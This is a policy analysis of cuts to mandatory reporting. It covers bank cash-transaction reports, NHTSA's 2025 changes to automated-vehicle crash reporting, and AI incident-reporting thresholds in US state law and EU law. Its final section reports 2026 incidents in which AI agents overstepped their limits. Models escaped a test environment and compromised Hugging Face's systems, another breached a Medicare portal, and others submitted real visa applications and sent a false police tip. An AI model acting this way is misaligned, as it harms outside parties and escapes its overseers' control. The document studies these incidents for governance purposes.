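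It's hard to say how much the reports help investigators. The tax investigators traced about 35 cases a year directly to currency transaction reports between 2020 and 2022. In fiscal year 2025, nearly 67 per cent of their investigations had a main subject who appeared in such reports, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*. Neither figure measures the reports' value, because the first leaves out cases that began elsewhere but were helped by a report, and the second may include cases in which the reports made no difference.

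The reports may also deter crime without anyone reading them. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said criminals change their behaviour to avoid a report, often in ways that make them easier to catch. Banks flagged more than 900,000 apparent attempts to split up transactions each year from 2019 to 2023. Some of those customers were probably protecting their privacy, since bankers told GAO that people who dislike giving personal details sometimes split deposits too. GAO didn't measure deterrence, and a higher threshold would still deter people from moving very large sums.

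An estimated 90 per cent of agencies said they could have used suspicious-activity reports instead of currency transaction reports, and 64 per cent said they could have done so about as efficiently. This is a strong argument for cutting currency transaction reports, but raising the threshold for them would also reduce suspicious-activity reports, because banks file many of those when a customer tries to stay under the current threshold of $10,000.

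A cut can also lead officials to use a database less. GAO (2026) found that six federal agencies' searches of a new register of company owners fell sharply in October 2024 and stayed generally low until March 2026. FinCEN attributed the decline to lawsuits, changes to the programme and a rule that exempted about 99 per cent of the companies previously required to report. The rule came in March 2025, so it can't have caused the initial fall. It may help explain why searches didn't recover, because investigators have little reason to search a register that omits nearly every company. A government that measured use after such a cut could mistake the cut's effect for evidence that nobody had needed the data.

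### How far the banking results carry over

American bank supervisors had plenty of other information when these cuts took effect. Examiners visited the banks, the banks inside each exempted group still filed Call Reports, and listed companies published accounts for investors. A regulator that depends on one report and has no inspectors could lose much more from a similar cut.

The regulators had also collected the same figures from thousands of banks for years, so their staff could say which items helped and which were nearly always blank. In a new field, officials may not yet know what they will need, and if they relied on a survey of current users, they would tend to delete items that hadn't had time to prove useful.

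Exempting firms by size works better in banking than it would in some other industries. The 1,400 companies that the Fed exempted in 2006 held 5 per cent of the industry's assets, which limited the damage they could do. A small chemical plant or AI developer might cause far more harm than its revenue would suggest.

The method may not work for AI either. Bisetti needed four years of share prices from nearly 200 similar companies on the two sides of a cutoff to detect a 7 per cent change. Too few companies build the most advanced AI models for such a comparison, so the effects of lighter reporting on them will be much harder to measure.

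## Before and after: crash reports from automated vehicles

In June 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) cut the crash reports it requires from companies that make or run automated vehicles. This is the closest completed example of a government cutting incident reports about AI systems. NHTSA has published four years of reports from before the change and more than a year from after it. It changed the rules for every company at once, so the only comparison available is with the past, unlike in the bank studies.

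### What the reports are for

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued under a law that lets the agency order companies to file reports, requires them to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver assistance system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Automated driving systems do all of the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat. Driver assistance systems steer and control the speed, but a person has to keep watching the road.

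NHTSA uses the reports to find defects. Staff use them to decide which crashes to investigate, and an investigation can lead to a forced recall. The agency's older early-warning reports were little use for this, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), because they arrived quarterly, covered a death only if someone had claimed or alleged a defect, and didn't show whether the car had automation. NHTSA issued the 2021 order to catch problems sooner, writing in it that the search for defects "does not and should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur" (quoted in FreightWaves' *Questioning new federal crash data requirements*). Companies therefore had to report every automated-driving crash, however minor, but only the more serious driver-assistance crashes.

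NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) changed the filing website but not the reporting requirements. A second amendment, in May 2023, included some changes the industry had sought, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). In late 2024, Reuters reported that one of the president-elect's transition teams had recommended abolishing the crash-reporting programme. NHTSA kept it and issued a third amendment, which took effect on June 16, 2025.

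### What changed

The table draws on NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), Sidley's comparison of the old and new rules in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), and release notes from Waymo (2025), which runs the largest American robotaxi fleet.

| | Before | After | Kind of cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a death, hospital treatment or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report in 1 day, update at 10 days | Report in 5 days | Later reports |
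| Minor automated-driving crashes | Report all of them | Report only if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck another vehicle or object | Higher threshold |
| Driver-assistance crashes serious only because a vehicle needed towing | Report in 5 days | No report | Higher threshold |
| Crashes that involved a pedestrian or cyclist without anyone hitting them | Report in 1 day | No report on that ground alone | Higher threshold |
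| Two companies responsible for one vehicle | Both report | One reports, unless the other has different information | Duplicates removed |
| Months without a crash | File a report saying so | No report | Fewer reports |
| Updates | At set intervals, and for any material change | Only for material changes to nine listed items | Fewer reports |
| The form | Includes address, zip code and whether police are investigating | Leaves these out and merges two airbag questions | Shorter form |

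The longer deadline for serious crashes looks like the safest of these cuts. NHTSA said its follow-up often didn't start for several days, so reports filed within 24 hours usually sat waiting. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet the 24-hour deadline. Most also contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, but that is less reassuring because a company with something to hide is the least likely to call.

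The delay could be longer for updates. A company that learns on June 2 that the damage to its car was much worse than it first reported now has until July 15 to tell NHTSA. Under the old rules, an update on a serious crash was due ten days after the first notice, whether or not anything had changed.

The $1,000 threshold exempts a narrow group of crashes from reporting. Suppose a van backs into a stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage. Nobody goes to hospital, no airbag opens, and both vehicles drive away. Before June 2025, the robotaxi company had to report a crash like this, but now it doesn't. If the robotaxi had backed into the van, the company would still have to report it. This is better than a plain damage limit because it still requires reports of minor crashes in which the automated vehicle hit something.

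The threshold may also exclude some injury crashes. Under the earlier rules, as NHTSA (2021) described them, any personal injury made an automated-driving crash reportable. The new wording requires either that someone was taken to hospital or that one of the property-damage conditions applies. If another car bumps a robotaxi and a passenger goes home with a sore neck, the crash seems to meet neither requirement. But companies may report such crashes anyway, because Waymo expects all injury crashes to remain reportable and NHTSA has told commenters that they do.

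However, NHTSA kept towing as a trigger for automated driving, so a scrape that costs very little to repair can still require a report within five days. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, combined NHTSA's files from before and after the change into a set of 2,450 automated-driving crashes. In 791 of them only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. The automated vehicle was usually stationary when it was hit, so damage can't explain the difference. Jang attributes it to fleet operators collecting any vehicle that can't resume driving itself, even if the only problem is a misaligned sensor. NHTSA dropped the towing trigger for driver assistance, where a tow is better evidence of a serious crash.

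Ending the empty monthly reports saved a lot of paperwork, but NHTSA lost a little information. When every company had to file something every month, NHTSA could see at once who hadn't. Now a company that files nothing may have had no crashes, or it may have failed to report them.

Some of the deleted boxes would be hard to replace from the rest of the form. Jang found 512 crashes for which the form named a police agency. In at least 237 of them, the company's written narrative didn't mention the police, so officials can't rely on the narrative to learn whether officers attended. Waymo still puts the address in its narratives, though NHTSA removes it from the public version. Companies now also state on the form whether an injury led to hospital treatment.

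### The burden estimates

The Paperwork Reduction Act required NHTSA to estimate the burden of the revised reports. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published that May, puts the burden at 19,208 hours a year, down 39 per cent from 31,319. NHTSA assumed 110 companies, 9,574 reports and updates a year, and about two hours for each.

| | Responses a year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
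| Driver assistance: five-day reports | 3,704 | 7,396 |
| Driver assistance: updates | 333 | 688 |
| Automated driving: five-day reports | 2,810 | 5,628 |
| Automated driving: monthly reports of minor crashes | 2,615 | 5,226 |
| Automated driving: updates | 112 | 268 |
| New accounts | – | 2 |
| Total | 9,574 | 19,208 |

At NHTSA's average labour cost of $126 an hour, the 12,111 hours saved are worth about $1.5 million a year, or roughly $14,000 for each company. NHTSA attributes 5,639 of the hours to categories of paperwork that it abolished. The rest comes from lighter rules, companies' growing experience and better estimates by NHTSA, but the notice doesn't give separate figures for these.

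The saving is therefore the difference between two forecasts made three years apart, and the new forecast looks high. NHTSA expects companies to report 5,425 automated-driving crashes a year. Jang's files contained only 3,773 automated-driving filings for more than five years, including duplicates and updates. The fleets are growing fast, so the number of reported crashes may reach the forecast, but if it doesn't, reporting will take well under 19,208 hours. The old rules would also have taken more than 31,319 hours if enough crashes had occurred, so the true saving could be larger or smaller than the official one.

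Inconsistencies in NHTSA's paperwork cast doubt on the precision of these numbers. The supporting statement gives the reduction as 12,111 hours in one place, by subtraction, and as 30,220.5 hours in another. It also puts the time per report at two hours, while the notice that will appear on the form puts it at about 30 minutes.

The same document more usefully estimates how long officials spend reading reports. NHTSA expects to review three-quarters of them in 15 minutes each and the rest in two hours each, for a total of 6,582 hours a year, or the work of three or four full-time analysts. Unlike the overloaded device reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration, NHTSA's staff expect to look at every report, so a cut in reporting is unlikely to help them find more defects, except by giving them more time for the reports that remain. Each minor crash report no longer filed saves an analyst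 about 15 minutes, worth $27, and the company two hours, worth $253, so most of the benefit goes to the companies.

### NHTSA's case and the objections

NHTSA defends the threshold by citing its experience reviewing thousands of reports. It believes "fender bender" crashes are less likely than others to give it something to act on, and it says it kept the types of report that had most informed its investigations. This is plausible, but the notice doesn't give the number of investigations that began with a minor crash or the number of minor crashes that staff followed up, so nobody outside the agency can check this.

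The agency's second argument is that it can request more information, such as mileage or road details, when it investigates. It also learns of problems from drivers' complaints and the press, and manufacturers must still report any safety defect they identify. These sources are less likely to alert it to a fault that shows up only as repeated trivial collisions, because people are unlikely to complain about those and newspapers are unlikely to cover them.

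NHTSA received fourteen comments on its plan to renew the reporting requirement, four of them from one person. Most supported renewal, and many asked for changes. NHTSA rejected nearly all of the changes, including some that would have reduced reporting. It kept driver-assistance systems in the order because reports on them had informed numerous investigations. It also refused to change the reporting deadline from five calendar days to five business days.

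It gave different reasons for rejecting the main requests for more information:

- **Mileage.** NHTSA sees the reports as an early warning of defects, not a way to rank companies, and thinks that collecting miles driven would change the programme's purpose and add to its burden.
- **Near misses.** Requiring reports when the vehicle avoided a collision would also increase the burden.
- **Verification.** Independent checks would delay reports that NHTSA wants while the evidence is fresh. It compares what companies file with police reports, press coverage and complaints, and investigates some crashes itself.

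NHTSA's answer on verification is its strongest, at least for first reports, and it wouldn't rule out auditing a sample of them months later. Its answer on near misses is the weakest, because NHTSA cites the burden without discussing what officials would learn, and a burden is a reason to refuse only if it outweighs that. Requiring companies to report every sudden stop would clearly be excessive, but requiring them to report cases where a safety driver had to grab the wheel to avoid a pedestrian might not be.

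Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, thought NHTSA was working on the wrong problem. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), the group welcomed the programme's survival but complained that many companies had "drastically underreported crashes" and that the amendment did nothing about it. It also objected to losing reports of driver-assistance crashes in which a vehicle was towed.

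NHTSA acknowledges gaps in the driver-assistance data and attributes them mainly to technology. According to its programme page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, many of these cars record little and can't send data to the manufacturer. Most belong to private drivers. A manufacturer may never hear about a crash, or may hear about it without learning that the system was on. A company whose cars transmit data after every crash can therefore look worse than a competitor that knows almost nothing about its cars' crashes. NHTSA can fine companies up to $27,874 a day for failing to report, but fines can't make a company report crashes it doesn't know about. The largest loss of driver-assistance coverage is therefore probably unrelated to the 2025 amendment.

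The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, took a different view of minor crashes. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78 per cent of them to the police. Before they could begin, they had to combine 1,692 records into 977 separate incidents. They welcomed the damage threshold because it could drastically reduce the number of records that researchers have to read.

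The institute's researchers wanted better information about the crashes that matter. They asked NHTSA to require mileage by month and place, to record injuries on the scale that police use, and to stop companies from redacting whole narratives. The researchers and NHTSA agree about fender benders, but the researchers want to use the reports to measure how safe the vehicles are, and NHTSA says the reports aren't meant for that.

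The public did lose one safety comparison. Waymo used to compare its rate of crashes involving any damage or injury with an estimate for human drivers. It stopped after the amendment, which excluded some minor crashes depending on who hit whom, because no data on human drivers has the same exclusion. Waymo called the new requirement "asymmetric" but acknowledged that it might suit the search for defects. It said the dropped comparison had been its least trustworthy, and it still publishes the ones for injuries and airbags.

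### Counting reports before and after

The simplest test of the amendment would be whether reports fell after June 2025, and they seem to have risen. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, a NHTSA presentation (Wiacek, 2026), gives yearly counts of crashes involving cars and other light vehicles with automated driving.

| | Crashes | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
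| July to December 2021 | 65 | 11 |
| 2022 | 148 | 12 |
| 2023 | 295 | 25 |
| 2024 | 495 | 41 |
| January to June 2025 | 434 | 72 |

All but the last two weeks of this period came under the old rules. Jang's data allows a rough estimate for the months that followed. Jang counts 1,622 crashes from January 2025 to August 2026, but excludes more cases than Wiacek does. For 2021 to 2024, Jang counts 828 crashes and Wiacek 1,003. If the same ratio holds for early 2025, about 360 of Jang's crashes happened in the first half of that year and about 1,260 in the next 14 months. That is a rise from about 60 a month to about 90, even though NHTSA had just made fewer crashes reportable. NHTSA's public files give the month of every crash, so someone could replace this estimate with exact monthly counts.

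We can learn very little about the rules from the increase, because the fleets were growing so quickly and more driving produces more crashes, whatever the reporting threshold. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites an industry estimate that American automated vehicles had driven 70 million miles in total by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Waymo alone passed 100 million in July 2025 and 200 million the following February, and by the end of June 2026 it had reached 271.3 million, according to Waymo. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that the order's counts depend on how much and where a system drives as well as how it behaves, so they are suitable for monitoring but not for comparing risk.

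Waymo's crash counts can be divided by miles driven, which makes the two periods easier to compare. Teoh and colleagues counted 372 crashes of Waymo vehicles with no driver from 2021 to 2024, over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. For June 2025 to April 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) found 648 Waymo crashes in four cities and estimated 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million. Reported crashes per mile were about a quarter lower after the change. The real drop was probably bigger, because Teoh and colleagues had excluded incidents that weren't true crashes or didn't happen on public roads.

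The threshold may not explain all of that fall. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police had already fallen by a third between 2023 and 2024, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, with no change in the rules. Better software or different streets could account for all of the later fall.

Another approach is to compare the severity of crashes reported before and after the change. If the threshold filtered out many minor crashes, serious ones should make up a larger share of those that remain. Jang's totals can be split at the start of 2025, but that is a little too early, since roughly a quarter of the later crashes still came under the old rules.

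| Share of crashes with | 2021 to 2024 | January 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An injury, an airbag or any vehicle towed | 29% | 50% |
| An injury, an airbag or the other vehicle towed | 14% | 16% |
| An injury or an airbag | 12% | 13% |
| A narrative that suggests a police report | 28% | 15% |

Nearly all of the increase in the first row consists of automated vehicles that their own operators towed, so it is weak evidence that the amendment filtered out less serious crashes. The shares of crashes with injuries and with airbag deployments hardly changed, and judging by the narratives, crashes became less serious. All of these measures have flaws. More of the later vehicles were driverless, and about half of the driverless vehicles that crashed had nobody inside who could be hurt. The last row depends on what companies chose to write. Still, if the amendment had removed half of all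 crashes from the reports and nothing else had changed, the share with an injury or an airbag deployment should have roughly doubled, but it hardly changed.

### Replaying the new rule on old crashes

A cleaner test would apply both sets of rules to the same crashes instead of comparing different periods. NHTSA could take the crashes that companies reported under the old rules and identify those that nobody would have had to report under the new ones. The fleet, roads and software would be the same, so any difference would be due to the rules. The agency could then check whether any of the crashes that would have gone unreported had led to an investigation or a recall, or had been part of a pattern that did.

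NHTSA doesn't report such a test in its case for the amendment. Wiacek, Teoh and colleagues, and Jang all sorted the old crashes, but for other purposes. Neither NHTSA nor Consumer Reports names an investigation that began with a type of report companies no longer have to file. That is somewhat reassuring, but only NHTSA knows what prompted each of its investigations, and it hasn't published a list.

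Existing studies suggest that the threshold could have removed perhaps half to two-thirds of the old reports. Of the 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that Jang studied, 29 per cent involved an injury, an airbag or a tow, and most of those would still be reportable, which leaves 71 per cent. The share that could be dropped is smaller than that, because the new rules also keep crashes in which the automated vehicle was the one that struck, which were 9 per cent of those that Teoh and colleagues studied, and crashes in which a pedestrian, cyclist, scooter rider or motorcyclist was hit, which were 11 per cent.

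How many reports the threshold would have removed depends on the cost of the damage, which the old data records poorly. Companies didn't have to give a dollar figure, and a phrase such as "sustained minor damage" could cover a wide range of costs. Automated vehicles carry expensive sensors in exposed places, so even a very light knock can cost more than $1,000. The 78 per cent that Teoh and colleagues judged too minor for the police is therefore a bad guide to the threshold's effect, because they deliberately ignored the price of sensors.

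Software could do much of the sorting, with some care. Jang used a language model to classify the narratives, and it correctly identified whether anyone had been injured, and how badly, 98 per cent of the time. It was much worse at identifying who hit whom. The contact points recorded on the form showed 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle, but the model recognised only 7 of them. Jang attributes this to the operators' wording, which the model tended to follow. A replay that relied on the narratives would wrongly discard many of the crashes that NHTSA most wanted to keep, so it should use the recorded contact points instead.

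The first crashes to examine are those in which another vehicle rear-ended an automated one. Wiacek counted about 435 of them, nearly a third of the total. In most cases the automated vehicle had stopped, often at a red light, and the driver behind was presumably at fault. But in about 50 cases it was slowing down when it was hit. If a fault made vehicles brake for no reason, it would show up in these cases, and at city speeds many of the collisions would do less than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash even when another vehicle hits the automated one. The agency could track these crashes with little added burden by asking each company for a quarterly count of the crashes it no longer reports, broken down by what its vehicle was doing at the time.

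A replay assumes that companies would have described the old crashes the same way if the description had determined whether they had to report them. But under the new rules, companies estimate the damage themselves and have a reason to estimate low. A replay also can't show how much minor reports help to find a defect that nobody has found yet.

NHTSA has a good opportunity to try it. The current order runs until April 2028, and the agency plans to replace it with a permanent regulation. When a commenter proposed changing the 30-second rule, NHTSA objected partly because the change would make new reports harder to compare with those filed under earlier versions of the order, so it values the old data. Wiacek's team has already classified 1,493 crashes. At the 15 minutes that NHTSA allows for a simple report, reviewing them all again would take about 370 hours and cost about $40,000.

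## AI incidents in 2026 and the reporting thresholds they met or missed

The American vehicle safety agency could compare the crash reports it received after it cut its reporting requirements with four years of earlier ones. The laws on general-purpose AI are too new for that kind of comparison. But during 2026 the public learned of a series of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) acted on real systems that their developers never meant them to touch. We can instead check each incident against the reporting thresholds that lawmakers chose and the lower ones they rejected.

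### What has to happen before a company must report

Three of California's four triggers for a "critical safety incident" apply only after someone has been harmed. For example, a developer that loses control of a model must report it only if a person dies or is injured. The fourth trigger, for a model that deceives its developer, can apply before any harm is done.

To count as a catastrophe, an incident must harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Damage to intangible property counts towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't.

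New York copied these triggers when it amended its RAISE Act in 2026. Illinois follows them closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", and a different list of harms (DLA Piper, 2025).

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; a catastrophe; or deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery |
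| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nearly the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | An incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

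The states' deadlines differ by a factor of five, but that matters only for events that reach the threshold.

### How California and New York raised their thresholds

California nearly had a much lower one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required a report of any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

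- a model acts autonomously in a way that no user requested;
- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the weights escape or leak by accident;
- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- someone uses a model without authorisation to cause or enable a critical harm.

"Critical harm" meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably serious. Incidents could be reportable even if no such harm had occurred yet, and the developer would have had 72 hours to tell the state's Attorney General. SB 53 gave companies more time and removed nearly all near misses from the reporting duty, leaving only the deception trigger.

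The vetoed bill was more lenient than SB 53 in some respects. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, a condition that SB 53 dropped. Its maximum fine for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or at least $10 million for most covered models. But the fine applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, but a large developer can be fined just for failing to report.

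In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weaker replacement, SB 53, to lobbying by the technology industry. The bill's sponsors did make concessions during the negotiations. A July 2025 draft still required annual independent audits, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law doesn't.

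The Legislature's own stated reason was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That explains why the heavier duties apply only above a revenue threshold, but not why an incident must involve harm. The biggest developers would have filed most of the near-miss reports, and they could easily afford to.

New York made a similar change after passing its law. The original text, published by the New York State Senate, defined a "safety incident" as one that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment replaced this with California's definition, which set a higher threshold, before any company had filed a report, so New York never saw what the lower threshold would have caught. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

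SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident in two ways. The definition for whistleblower protections covers theft of a model's weights that damages property, while the definition for company reports covers such theft only if it causes death or injury. If thieves used stolen weights to cause $10 million of damage without hurting anyone, an employee responsible for such risks could have legal protection for telling the Attorney General, but the company wouldn't have to report the theft to the state.

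### The Hugging Face case

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills internally. The models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to the paper, OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and told the EU's AI Office.

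California officials said the incident didn't meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The statute supports their reading. Models that escape a test environment are arguably out of their developer's control, but loss of control must cause death or injury to be reportable, and no account of the case mentions either. Damage to part of one company's systems is far below the $1 billion threshold. The deception trigger might have applied if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, but breaking into another company doesn't meet it.

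Under California's law, a model can escape its developer's test and break into another business without anyone having to tell the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both that law and the broader SB 1047, called choosing the narrower one a mistake. SB 1047 would probably have covered the incident as a critical failure of controls, though OpenAI could have argued that the failure didn't demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

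The reporting threshold deprived California's officials of little detail in this case. The state's report form requires very little information, and officials could learn more from what OpenAI published and from METR's own investigation, published in late August. But the threshold left the state with no guarantee of hearing about the incident within 15 days, or at all. OpenAI must also send California regular summaries of risks from internal use, which might mention the incident later.

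California's emergency office must send the Legislature its first annual summary of critical safety incidents by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will cover only incidents that fit the statutory definition, so legislators who rely on it may conclude that few incidents occurred in 2026.

### Whether EU law required the report

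Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch think it was reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required a report in this case, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The Act's wording is open to dispute on at least three points.

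The first concerns harm. Nobody died and the disruption wasn't irreversible, so the category most likely to apply is serious harm to property. But it isn't clear whether a compromised computer system counts as damaged property, or how much damage is serious. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition vague or undefined, which industry has criticised. The Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which strongly suggests its drafters thought the definition covered them. OpenAI has signed the Code, but the Code is voluntary and can't widen a definition in the Act.

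The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI system, meaning a working product or tool, but the duty to report falls on developers of models. This mismatch is a weak objection in the Hugging Face case, because an agent running in a test with access to software tools looks enough like a system.

Incidents during testing are harder to classify because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company whose unreleased model escaped from an internal test could argue that the Act didn't apply yet. The AI Office could reply that the exemption ended once the model reached a real business. Regulators would want to hear about such an incident, and whether the company has to report it shouldn't depend on whether the model had a release date.

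OpenAI had good reasons to file even if it doubted that it had to. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which reduced the legal risk of filing. On August 2, soon after the incident, the Commission also gained the power to enforce the reporting duty. OpenAI filed in Europe, where it couldn't be sure whether the duty applied, while California's threshold is precise enough that it could safely conclude it owed no report there.

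In the crying-wolf model, vague rules backed by fines produce too many reports. That is a real danger with thousands of banks but a much smaller one with perhaps twenty developers, and here the effect seems to have helped the regulator.

It's less clear what the AI Office did with the report. The Office presented a review of recent developments, including incidents, to an advisory body on November 16. The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI policy research group, points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation of an incident or make developers routinely share what they learn with each other.

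### The other cases of 2026

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but it submitted the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said the incident hadn't compromised its systems. In another test, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) is the source for both accounts.

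In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for Medicare data, and the government didn't hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Several companies had test incidents resembling the one at Hugging Face. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), Google said on September 18 that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a test. CNN had reported a similar case at Meta in August.

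| Case | Event | Company detected it | Authorities told | Public told | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | – | By October | October | Voluntary disclosure |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | – | September | By November | Late notice to the government |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | – | EU, by September 8 | By August 24 | Voluntary disclosure, and a filing under a disputed duty |
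| Police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | October | Voluntary disclosure |
| Four test incidents (Anthropic) | – | – | – | July 30 to September 9 | Voluntary disclosure |
| Test incident (Google) | – | – | – | September 18 | Company statement |

A dash means that the accounts named above don't give the date. The table also doesn't show every route by which incidents became public. It leaves out, for example, an incident with an Anthropic model that British government testers reported. GovAI found that the public had learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had breached and government evaluators. None of these cases seems to have become public through a mandatory report to a regulator, partly because the state laws keep incident reports confidential.

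In the Philadelphia case, the only one with all four dates, most of the delay came before the tip was detected. Detection took at least seven weeks, and Anthropic then told the police within perhaps two weeks. The police criticised the delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which they put at roughly two months.

All the legal deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred. A 72-hour deadline would have saved only days here, had one applied, while a weekly check of what the agents had sent to outside websites might have saved most of the two months. The visa case also suggests that faster detection would have helped more than a reporting deadline, because the model filed applications in May and again in August. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, but it doesn't set a standard for how quickly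 they should find one.

### The federal response in October

The White House responded unusually quickly to the visa disclosure. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents with their models "immediately" and to remedy any harm without delay, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for companies to report breaches and other incidents.

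No general federal law requires such reports. A company that depends on federal contracts or goodwill may still feel bound by the demand, but it can't look up what counts, how soon "immediately" is or what happens if it doesn't report.

The day after the task force's meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary guidance that is much more precise. Hoefer describes its central term, a "control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It does not count if an outsider manipulated the agent into misbehaving, for example by hiding instructions in text that it read.

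The guidance separately defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It gives companies channels for sharing information about control incidents and near misses with the three agencies. It also recommends that they preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs, and find the root cause. This is far more than the short statement California requires, but all of it is voluntary.

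### Which thresholds would have caught these cases

The next table applies four thresholds to the known cases. Officials have ruled on only one entry, California's on Hugging Face. The others are judgements based on the wording of each text and the published facts, so a regulator could reasonably disagree.

| Case | California now | Vetoed SB 1047 | EU AI Act | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
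| Hugging Face | No | Probably | Disputed | Probably |
| Test incidents at Anthropic and Google | No | Possibly | Disputable on the same grounds | Arguable |
| Medicare portal | No | Possibly | Possibly, for a similar breach in the EU | Probably |
| Visa applications | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably |
| Police tip | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably |

The first column would be the same under New York's and Illinois's laws. Illinois's governor signed its law on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that same month. When both laws take effect in January 2027, companies will have to report incidents more quickly than in California, but they still won't have to report events like these.

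SB 1047 would have missed some cases too. Twenty incomplete visa applications are a clear example of what its drafters meant by a model acting in a way no user requested, but it's hard to argue that they demonstrably raised the risk of mass casualties. A threshold tied to catastrophe excludes mundane failures even when it doesn't require actual harm. The federal definition depends on whether the agent broke through a control, so it can include a trivial event with a worrying cause.

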